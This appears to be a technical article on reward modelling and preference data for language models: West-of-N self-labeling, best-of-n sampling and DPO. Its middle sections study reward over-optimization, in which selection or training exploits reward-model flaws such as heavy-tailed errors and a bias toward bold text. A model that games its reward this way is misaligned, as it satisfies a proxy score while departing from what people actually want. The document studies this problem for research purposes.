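Labels can improve even when the theorem gives no useful guarantee. In the normal-error model, the scores occasionally make a wrong order look nearly certain, which puts ε close to 1 and makes the theorem uninformative. The calculated label errors still fall to 0.1% at n = 64, because errors that large are rare under a normal distribution. How much a larger pool helps therefore depends on how often the base model makes very large mistakes, which only an experiment can show.

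### Results on Reddit summaries

The main experiments used TL;DR, which has 64,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries that people had compared, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 pairs of chat responses. The policy and the reward models were all versions of T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. A further experiment used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings.

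Pace and colleagues trained the base model on half of the human labels. They used only the prompts from the other half of the data and sampled 64 responses to each. They could then compare the new pairs with the human labels they had set aside.

They tested each reward model in two ways. Accuracy is how often it agrees with people on held-out pairs. For the best-of-64 win rate, the reward model picks its favourite of 64 responses, and a separate judge compares the pick with a single response from the same policy. The judge here is a smaller T5 model that had learned from held-out human labels. Pace and colleagues report these results for TL;DR:

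| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy where people were confident | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus self-labeled pairs with n = 2 | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best-vs-random pairs | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus West-of-N pairs | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |
| All of the human labels | 71.6% | 78.4% | 89.7% |

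Each win rate comes from about 1,000 prompts, so its standard error is about one percentage point. The gain from 85.2% to 90.4% is 5.2 points, well above that error.

With n = 2, the base model labels the only two responses it gets, and training on the new pairs slightly hurts performance. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain that one shouldn't expect a gain, because a model that trains on all of its own labels performs as it did before. Self-training therefore needs some selection, which a larger pool provides.

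The best-vs-random result is harder to explain. In the normal-error model, these pairs have fewer label errors at n = 64 than pairs from pools of two (9% against 25%), yet they produced the least accurate reward model in the table. But they also raised the win rate by almost two points. The two tests differ, since the held-out pairs used to measure accuracy contain summaries from other models, while the win rate depends on finding the best of the policy's own summaries. Whatever the cause, the number of label errors doesn't explain these results by itself.

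West-of-N pairs did at least as well as the human labels they replaced. Pace and colleagues think this is because West-of-N pairs are sampled from the policy, while the human pairs are off-policy. If so, some of the advantage does not come from lower noise.

The accuracy gain also calls for caution because the base model that labeled the pairs was already as accurate on TL;DR as the new reward model, at 72.5%. On the helpfulness data, the base model scored 66.9% and the new one 66.7%; on harmlessness, they scored 71.4% and 72.3%. The 70.9% in the table belongs to a reward model that learned from the same human labels but scores responses one at a time. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from transferring the base model's accuracy at comparing pairs to a model that scores single responses. This is useful because reinforcement learning requires such a model, but it doesn't mean that the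 new model has learned more about human preferences than the model that labeled its data.

Pace and colleagues then used the reward models for reinforcement learning. According to the T5 judge, the trained policy beat the original one 85.1% of the time with the West-of-N reward model and 82.2% with the base one. According to GPT-4, the figures were 70.9% and 69.2%, a difference that could be chance. These are the only results on trained policies, and those policies learned from the reward models' scores, not from the pairs. Cleaner labels ought to help DPO too, but a policy that trains on the pairs can also learn other differences between chosen and rejected responses, which this experiment doesn't test.

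### How label accuracy changed with n

To check the labels directly, Pace and colleagues asked GPT-4 which response in each selected pair was better and counted how often it agreed with the label. Agreement rose with n and exceeded GPT-4's agreement with human labels, even those the annotators had been confident about. The new reward model's accuracy also rose with n, starting below the base model's at n = 2 and soon passing it.

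Pace and colleagues had considered that the labels might get worse in a large enough pool, because the search could start to find text that exploits flaws in the base model. They saw no decline up to n = 64, the largest pool they tried, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in pools of several hundred.

GPT-4's agreement is an imperfect measure of label accuracy. The best and worst of 64 summaries usually differ so much that any competent judge can order them. Producing such easy pairs is an advantage of the method, but it means that the comparison with human labels partly compares easy pairs with hard ones. A bias that GPT-4 and the base model share, such as a preference for more detailed summaries, would also make them agree more often as n grows, whether or not people would agree with them. The policy's responses were at most 128 tokens long, so a length bias could have less effect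 than it would on the long answers of current chat models.

As n grew, the selected responses also became steadily less probable under the policy, although at n = 64 they were still orders of magnitude more probable than the human-labeled responses. Dropping the least probable pairs improved the responses that the new reward model picked from a pool. Removing the lowest-confidence pairs improved both those responses and the model's accuracy, even after selection from 64 responses.

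The confidence filter can hurt when the labels come from humans. Stiennon and colleagues, who collected the TL;DR comparisons in 2020, found that dropping low-confidence human pairs made their reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest this is because human data is scarce, so filtering leaves too little of it, and because a human label on a close pair still carries some information about human preferences, while the base model's label is mostly a guess.

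### Smaller gains from weaker base models

West-of-N improved every base model that Pace and colleagues tried, but it helped the weaker ones less:

| Dataset and source of the base labels | Base accuracy | With West-of-N | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, contrasting prompts | 60.3% | 61.1% | 0.8 |
| Anthropic Helpful, people | 65.5% | 66.7% | 1.2 |
| TL;DR, a language model | 68.6% | 69.9% | 1.3 |
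| Anthropic Harmless, people | 70.2% | 72.3% | 2.1 |
| TL;DR, people | 70.9% | 72.5% | 1.6 |

For "contrasting prompts", the developers prompted a model once for, say, a coherent summary and once for an incoherent one, and assumed that the first was better. The resulting labels are poor, and a pool of 64 did little to make up for it. A larger n therefore helps least when the reward model is bad, which is when a developer most needs cleaner labels.

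Pace and colleagues also repeated the process after reinforcement learning, sampling new pools from the improved policy and using the first West-of-N reward model to label them. The next reward model was less accurate on human pairs (71.5%, down from 72.5%), but its best-of-64 win rate was higher. The win rate rose by 0.8 points (90.4% to 91.2%) with the T5 judge, which was trained on human labels, and by 5.8 points (75.0% to 80.8%) with GPT-4. Pace and colleagues conclude that held-out human pairs understate the benefit of on-policy data. The reward model may have improved on the policy's own responses, but it may instead have moved away from people's preferences and towards a language model's.

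### Later tests and related methods

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, included West-of-N as a baseline for their method, and it did much less well. They added West-of-N pairs to data labeled by humans (or, for UltraFeedback, by GPT-4) and trained several small reward models. On TL;DR, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. On a question-answering dataset, the extra pairs reduced the accuracy of Gemini-Nano-1, Gemini-Nano-2 and PaLM 2-XXS by 2 to 3 points. On UltraFeedback, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 8.6.

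This was not an exact replication. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, wrote the responses, so the pairs weren't on-policy, a property that Pace and colleagues consider important. The reward models also started from a full set of labels instead of half. Still, the result suggests that the gains depend on the setup. Shen and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't need a pool. A language model writes one response and then deliberately rewrites it to be better or worse, so the label is known before the second response exists. This method gave larger gains on TL;DR, between 0.8 and 2.7 points.

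He and colleagues select pairs in a similar way, by discarding prompts. They use their reward model to label existing pairs of responses, keep the pairs on which its confidence is at least 80%, train it on them, and repeat. A larger pool can yield a confident pair for nearly every prompt, but it requires more sampling. Starting from one-sixteenth of the human labels, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 68.8% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, after three rounds. With all the human labels, it reached 86.2%.

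They also ran DPO, which Pace and colleagues did not. A 2-billion-parameter policy scored 2.29 out of 10 on the chat test MT-Bench when the improved reward model labeled its training pairs, compared with 1.76 when the original one did. The better labels produced a better policy, though both scores are very low.

Confident labels can still pass on a systematic bias. When He and colleagues applied the method to the small existing reward model PairRM, its accuracy rose from 39.8% to 88.9% on safety questions but fell from 53.3% to 43.0% on difficult chat questions. They attribute a similar drop in another model to answer length, because the ordinary chat questions in RewardBench tend to favour longer answers and the difficult ones simpler answers.

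Among later papers on self-training reward models, *GRAM-R²* (2025) identifies the accumulation of errors from noisy labels over successive rounds as a main challenge, and *ConsistRM* (2026) describes a reward model that trains without human labels. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse what reward models learn from best-vs-worst pairs, but they assume error-free selection, so their results don't test how selection affects label noise.

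When the labeler is usually wrong, drawing more samples can make its labels more consistent without making them correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a method in which a model answers a math problem many times, treats its most common answer as correct, and trains towards it. Raising the number of answers from 16 to 64 made the labels vary less and the training steadier. But on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult competition, the most common answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model was nearly always wrong. As training went on, the model gave that answer increasingly often, until almost all of its attempts agreed and its accuracy had fallen to zero.

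## When a larger pool finds the reward model's mistakes

Pace and colleagues saw no decline in label accuracy up to n = 64, but earlier work had found that best-of-n sampling can give worse results when the pool is large enough. Researchers call this over-optimization, which means selecting so strongly for a high score that true reward stops rising or starts to fall. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

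### How true reward rises and falls with n

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge responses at many pool sizes would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the true reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. At each n, they picked the response with the highest proxy score and looked up its gold score.

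As n grew, the pick's average gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising. With the policy's average gold score set to zero, the curve follows

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence of the best-of-n policy from the original one, and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 responses, then tested it successfully on pools of up to 60,000.

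In the normal-error model, the pick's true reward grows almost linearly with d, so b would be zero. Independent normal errors therefore can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps.

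The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The next table uses invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25, to show what this means for pool size.

| n | d | True reward of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The peak is very flat because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Any pool from 64 to 1,000 gives nearly the same result, and n = 16 already gives most of the benefit. The peak's position is much more sensitive to the reward model. Doubling b to 0.5 moves the peak from n = 147 to n = 6, and a pool of 147 is then no better than a single sample.

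A developer who raises n past the curve's peak generates more samples and gets a worse chosen response on average, but most of the preference labels may still be right. As long as the curve is above zero, the chosen response is still better on average than a random one from the same policy.

Results on individual prompts can be much worse than the average. Gao and colleagues show what a 12-million-parameter proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, it picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34, and it picked the same sentence from 1,000. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

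### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and b fell smoothly as they grew, so over-optimization set in later. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while using 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

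The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion because its initial responses were better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, and the positions of the peaks don't carry over to current systems. The gold model stood in for people and labeled every pair without noise, so the results omit both labeling noise and any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble human judges.

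When a reward model is trained on noisy labels, performance can start to decline at ordinary pool sizes. In a 2023 simulation by Dubois and colleagues, 25% of the reward model's training labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree, and best-of-n got worse once n passed 16. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites this result and reports its own test of a reward model with little training data, in which performance declined above n = 32.

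DPO can also over-optimize, even though it has no separate reward model during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compares trained policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with their KL divergence from the reference model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), fits the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline in win rates. The experiment varies how far training moves the policy, not the pool size, so it shows a second way to over-optimize with the same pairs. Performance also declines in some DPO experiments with hundreds of samples per prompt.

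### What two papers from 2026 change

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from the original, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

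$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

K limits how selective the policy can be. How well good responses can be identified depends on M, and once K passes log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further selection. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so a reward model with more training data can support a larger pool. Aouad and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that suggest the useful pool size grows somewhere between the square root of M and M itself.

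They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they searched pool sizes up to 8,192 for the highest average gold score. With clean labels, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, it still explained about 95%. For the smallest proxies, plain log M fit about equally well, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

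The growth is very slow. When M increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √log M increases by only 40%. More comparisons can therefore move the peak in Gao and colleagues' curve, but it takes a great deal of data.

The other paper, Sriraman and Block's *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (March 2026), is about whether best-of-n is a good way to use a pool at all. An earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues had found it worse than a more complicated method when the aim is a high average reward. Sriraman and Block look at win rate instead. They measure the reward model's quality by ε, the rate at which it misorders two random responses, which is the label error rate at n = 2. Their upper bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a comparison policy has two parts. The first shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a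 response as good as the comparison policy's, and the second grows roughly as n·ε. With the right n, the worst-case guarantee for best-of-n is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for any method of sampling and scoring.

The n·ε term arises because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it is in a single sample. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses are worse than all the others, but the reward model scores them highest and ranks the rest perfectly. It then orders 98% of random pairs correctly, which would be an excellent result on a reward-model test. The next table shows how often the top-scored response is one of the bad ones, which is also the label error rate for best-vs-worst pairs.

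| n | Label errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 400 | 98% |

Here the reward model becomes far worse as the pool grows, whereas in the normal-error model label errors had almost vanished by n = 64. A test on random pairs can't distinguish the two situations in advance, because the reward model here looks much better at n = 2.

Sriraman and Block's worst-case guarantee is loose for realistic reward models. The reward models in the West-of-N experiments disagreed with people on about 30% of pairs. At that rate, n·ε already exceeds 1 at n = 4, where the guarantee is uninformative because a shortfall in win rate can't be more than 1. The result shows that n can be too large, but it doesn't give developers a usable limit.

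### Why the tails of the error matter

Whether a larger pool keeps helping depends on how common very large errors are, that is, on the tail of the error distribution. Extreme values become rare very quickly in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but remain fairly common in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of wealth.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results about the expected true reward of a response whose score is above a threshold. They assume, as in the normal-error model, that the score is the true reward plus an independent error.

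- If the error's tail is light enough, the expected true reward keeps growing as the threshold rises, without limit if true reward itself has no upper bound.
- If the error's tail is heavy and the true reward's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected true reward eventually falls back to the policy's average.

Best-of-n is similar to a threshold because the score needed to rank first rises with n, so the same reasoning applies. When errors are light-tailed, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 5 that a very high score usually requires a good response as well. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is most likely to come from one very large error, and the response itself is then an ordinary sample from the policy.

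Errors whose probability falls by a constant factor with each extra point (exponential tails) lie between these two cases. If true rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and errors have the same standard deviation but exponential tails on both sides, the expected true reward of the chosen response approaches 1.41 as n grows and never exceeds it. With normal errors of the same standard deviation, it is 1.66 at n = 64 and still rising.

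Heavy tails also affect the labels. If large errors are equally common in both directions, then in a huge pool the best-scored and worst-scored responses are both selected because of error. Both are of average quality, so the label is right only half the time. As n grew, the label error rate would fall at first and then rise back towards 50%.

Kwa and colleagues also show that keeping the policy close to the reference model isn't reliable protection. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence by producing a hugely overrated response on rare occasions, while its true reward barely changes.

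Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a heavy upper tail in the scores of Starling 7B, an open reward model. Its scores for 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would write it with a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so no practical pool would contain it. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though only for the models tested, which are now old.

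If errors are light-tailed, the theorem implies that true reward should keep rising, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true reward aren't independent. In their example, true rewards are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores responses exactly, except for middling ones, whose true reward is within 1 of the mean. Its errors on those have a standard deviation of 2, but still average zero at every level of quality. A score above 5 is then more than 10,000 times likelier to belong to a middling response than to one whose true reward is above 5. However high the threshold, the pick's expected true reward therefore stays below 1, the top of the middling range, even though the errors are light-tailed.

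Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail below the average than above it, and outstanding responses were rarer than a normal distribution would predict. This may be another reason for caution, because when a policy seldom writes an outstanding response, one that the reward model overrates is more likely to get the top score.

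### Bold text and lists

Formatting bias is one example of an error that depends on the response. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, made pairs of responses that were identical except that one had bold text. An unbiased judge would favour the bold version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo favoured it 89.5% of the time, and four of the six open models did so at least 95% of the time. In one case, GPT-4 ranked one solution to a trigonometry problem below another, then ranked it higher once some of its words were in bold.

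They then trained four reward models. For the baseline, they removed responses with the formatting in question from the training data. For the other three, they added small sets of pairs in which the response with bold text, a list, or either of the two was always chosen. When such pairs made up only 0.7% of the data, the model favoured bold text 88.0% of the time, up from 57.5%.

Next, they sampled responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used each of the four reward models to pick the best of n. With every reward model, the share of picks with bold text or lists rose as n increased. With the one biased towards both, the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

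An increase in lists among the picks doesn't prove that the reward model is biased, since some questions are best answered with a list. The baseline reward model favoured lists only 51.0% of the time in the matched pairs, yet its picks also contained more lists as n grew. But the increase was generally larger for the biased reward models, whose added training pairs contained no information about the quality of the content.

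Training on pairs carries the bias into the policy. Zhang and colleagues ran DPO with the doubly biased reward model on best-vs-worst pairs from pools of five:

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| After one round of DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| After three rounds with fresh samples | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

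The win rate tripled as the formatting became more common. AlpacaEval 2 doesn't correct for formatting, and its GPT-4 Turbo judge probably favours it too, so some of the measured improvement may come from that preference. The experiment doesn't vary n for DPO, but larger pools would probably strengthen the effect because they lead to more formatted picks.

A reward model can be trained with two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, with only the quality output used for scoring. This reduced the rate at which the model favoured bold text from 89.0% to 50.5%, with little or no loss of accuracy on most kinds of question. It worked better than deleting every training pair with formatted responses, which removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

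### Keeping a large pool without trusting the top score

A developer who suspects over-optimization can reduce n, but this also gives up some of the benefit of selection. Several methods instead keep the large pool and change the selection rule.

Tianqi Liu, Yao Zhao and colleagues introduced one of them in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023). It accepts each response at random, with probability

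$$\exp\!\left(\frac{S - S_{\max}}{\tau}\right)$$

where S is the response's score, S_max is the highest score, and τ is a temperature that the developer sets. The top-scored response always passes, and lower-scored ones pass less often. The developer then forms training pairs from the accepted responses. These follow approximately the reference probability times exp(S/τ), the form that the best policy takes in the derivation of DPO. The pairs therefore resemble samples from the policy that DPO is trying to reach.

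Soft best-of-n uses the same exponential weights but draws a single response from the pool, with probability

$$\frac{\exp(S_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j/\tau)}$$

A very small τ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives a random pick. Aouad and colleagues tested this kind of weighting alongside best-of-n and found the same slow growth with training data, so it is still limited by what the reward model has learned.

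Sriraman and Block propose a rule that uses only the ranking. It picks a response at random from the top 1/m of the pool, where the developer sets m. With n = 64 and m = 16, it picks one of the four highest-scored responses. The next table applies the three rules to a pool of four, with τ = 0.5 and m = 2.

| Score | Chance of acceptance, rejection sampling | Chance of selection, soft best-of-n | Chance of selection, top half at random |
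|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 66% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 24% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 14% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.0 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The exponential rules help when the leading scores are close, because a small error no longer decides the outcome, but they do little about large errors. If the pool also contained a bad response with a mistaken score of 5, soft best-of-n would choose it 99.6% of the time, and rejection sampling would accept almost nothing else. The top-half rule would choose it one time in three, because the size of the lead doesn't affect that rule.

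In the earlier example with 1% of badly overrated responses, setting m to 16 keeps the chance of picking one at about 16%, whether the pool has 64 responses or 400. But ordinary best-of-16 does about as well, at 15%, and needs far fewer responses. The rule makes a large pool safe but not much more useful. Sriraman and Block themselves expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the main method wherever developers can tune n.

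MBR-BoN, which Jinnai and colleagues introduced, adds information that the score doesn't contain. It selects the response with the highest value of

$$S + w \cdot (\text{average similarity to the responses in the pool})$$

MBR (minimum Bayes risk) is an older method from machine translation that picks the most typical output. A separate model turns each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The developer sets the weight w. The rule is ordinary best-of-n when w is zero, and the score has no effect on the choice when w is very large.

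The method assumes that a reward model is less reliable on unusual responses. If most answers to the riddle mentioned sponges, the one about tornadoes would lose points for being unlike the rest. Jinnai and colleagues measure similarity of meaning because probabilities are too sensitive to wording. For example, "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as entirely different responses in a KL divergence.

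Typical responses aren't always better, though. If only one response in the pool solves a hard problem, MBR-BoN penalizes it for being different from the rest. The method also can't correct a bias toward a feature that most of the pool already has, such as lists when 57% of responses contain them.

Jinnai and colleagues first used MBR-BoN to select answers, with up to 128 responses per prompt and three fairly weak reward models. They treated a stronger reward model, Eurus, as the truth. The weak models' rankings correlated with Eurus's at only 0.32 to 0.40. The responses MBR-BoN picked scored lower than best-of-n's on the weak models, but higher on Eurus in most settings. To set w, they tried many values on separate prompts and kept the one that did best on Eurus. For the most accurate weak model, this was 20, the largest value they tried, so the best results came from weighting typicality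 heavily.

They then tested the method for DPO. They built two sets of preference pairs from pools of 128 responses, using MBR-BoN to select the chosen response in one set and plain best-of-n in the other. Both sets used the lowest-scored response as the rejected one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each set, repeated the training three times, and scored the results with Eurus. The MBR-BoN pairs gave better policies on average. As a baseline, they also trained on pairs from pools of two, which gave Eurus scores of 1140.0 on general instructions, 1556.9 on helpfulness and 433.3 on harmlessness. Both sets of pairs from pools of 128 gave significantly higher scores.

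So even with a weak reward model and no correction, pairs from 128 responses trained a better policy than pairs from two. The test didn't include pool sizes in between, where plain best-of-n might have done even better. Any bias that Eurus shares with the weaker reward model would also make the larger pool look better than it is.

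## Controlled tests of how much the chosen response's quality matters

Pairing the best and worst responses from a larger pool, as Jinnai and colleagues did, gives both a better chosen response and a worse rejected one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the chosen and rejected responses separately and concluded that the quality of the chosen response largely determines how well DPO works. On their account, a larger pool helps mainly because it is more likely to contain an excellent response.

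### What DPO learns from a set of pairs

Suppose DPO had unlimited pairs and a model flexible enough to fit them all. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) derives what the policy would become. For any two responses A and B to the same prompt, the policy with the lowest loss satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)/\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} = \left(\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

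where P(A ≻ B) is the share of their pairs in which A is the chosen response. The left side is the factor by which training changes the odds of writing A instead of B. If A is the chosen response in 60% of the pairs, the odds in the data are 1.5. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the policy's odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

Pan and colleagues prove a related result for pairs whose two sides are independent. Let p_c be the distribution of chosen responses and p_r that of rejected ones. The policy that minimises the loss is then

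$$\pi(y) \propto \left(\frac{p_c(y)}{p_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where ∝ means that one rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The proof doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose a starting policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. If 60% of the chosen responses and 50% of the rejected ones are good, the formula gives a policy that answers well 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. The results are the same if 50% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones are good. The formula treats the two sides alike, so it doesn't by itself make the chosen response more important.

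Pan and colleagues base their argument for an asymmetry on where the distributions of chosen and rejected responses overlap. Two sets of rejected responses may differ only among answers that are rarely chosen, such as mediocre and terrible ones. The ratio is close to zero for those answers in either case, so the trained policy is much the same. The argument holds when the chosen responses are clearly better than the rejected ones, and less well when the two are similar.

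They also think it unreasonable to expect a policy to be much better than the chosen responses it was trained on. At β = 1, with rejected responses drawn from the reference policy, their formula gives a policy identical to the chosen distribution. At lower β, the policy can be much better than the chosen responses. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives the rejected responses that lead DPO to a given target when the chosen ones are ordinary samples from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, chosen responses that average the 50th percentile and rejected responses that average the 33rd can be enough to train a policy equivalent to best-of-6, whose answers average the 86th. Some experiments with stronger teachers also find that the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses matters more than absolute quality.

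### A larger pool also pushes the policy further

Pan and colleagues don't apply their formula to pools of different sizes, but the calculation is short. Let u again be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given one. As Gui and colleagues showed, picking the best of n multiplies a response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. If the rejected response is a fresh sample from the same policy, this factor is also the ratio p_c/p_r. The trained policy is then

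$$\pi(y) \propto u^{(n-1)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

which is the best-of-m policy for m = 1 + (n − 1)/β. With n = 5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 40, so training on the best of five pushes the policy as far as picking the best of 41. The next table gives m for other settings.

| n | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 41 |
| 16 | 16 | 31 | 151 |
| 64 | 64 | 127 | 631 |

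Raising n at a fixed β therefore improves the chosen responses but also trains the policy harder on the score. An experiment that compares pools of 5 and 64 at β = 0.1 also compares a policy near best-of-41 with one near best-of-631. If the larger pool does worse, its pairs may be good and β too low. Training the policy only as hard at n = 64 as at n = 5 would require raising β from 0.1 to about 1.6. Pan and colleagues note that developers commonly set β between 0.03 and 0.1, whatever the pool size.

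The extra push also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. In the earlier example, 1% of responses are bad but get the reward model's highest scores. With n = 5, one of these is the chosen response in 5% of pairs. A policy that behaved like best-of-41 would produce such a response 34% of the time. A developer who inspected the pairs would find 95% of the labels correct, but could not tell from that figure how bad the trained policy could become.

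These numbers assume that the two sides of a pair are independent. In a real pool, the rejected response never outscores the chosen one. A deterministic reward model ranks A above B whenever they are paired, so the odds in the data are infinite and training can always lower the loss by widening the gap between the two responses. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β. Pan and colleagues used two passes over the data and a very low peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so their run may stop well short of the table's values. The table therefore shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

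The loss can also be low when the policy hasn't learned to write the chosen response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the example of a policy that writes the chosen response with probability 0.1 and the rejected one with probability 0. The DPO loss is already at its minimum, so training on this pair doesn't raise the 0.1.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, observed a related problem in a language model. A training step on a single pair made the chosen response and a lightly reworded version of it more probable, but a step on a whole batch of pairs made many of the chosen responses less probable. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to similarity between responses, since an update for one response also changes the probabilities of others like it. Better chosen responses can help only to the extent that training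 moves the policy towards them.

### Five tiers of response quality

For their main experiment, Pan and colleagues took prompts from two public datasets, UltraFeedback (41,633 prompts) and Open Assistant 2 (4,603). They combined the datasets' responses with others from Mistral models and scored them all with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an open reward model. For each prompt they kept five responses, labeled best, high, medium, low and worst. They then used DPO with β = 0.1 to train Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations of these tiers. This 8-billion-parameter model had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and its length-controlled win rate before DPO was 12.7%. Each result below is the average of three training runs.

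| Chosen | Rejected | Average margin, UltraFeedback | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 25.8% | 15.2% |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 3.97 | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 2.29 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

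On UltraFeedback, better chosen responses raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%, while keeping the best chosen response and varying the rejected one moved it only between 33.6% and 36.5%. The chosen response still mattered more after adjusting for the unequal score gaps between tiers. Its average score rose by 4.0 points from low to best, which works out to 2.7 percentage points of win rate per point of score. The rejected response's average score fell by 5.3 points from high to worst, which works out to 0.5 percentage points per point.

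The best-high pairs had a smaller average margin than the low-worst pairs (2.29 against 3.64), yet they produced a win rate almost eight points higher. If margin mattered most, the low-worst pairs would have produced the higher win rate.

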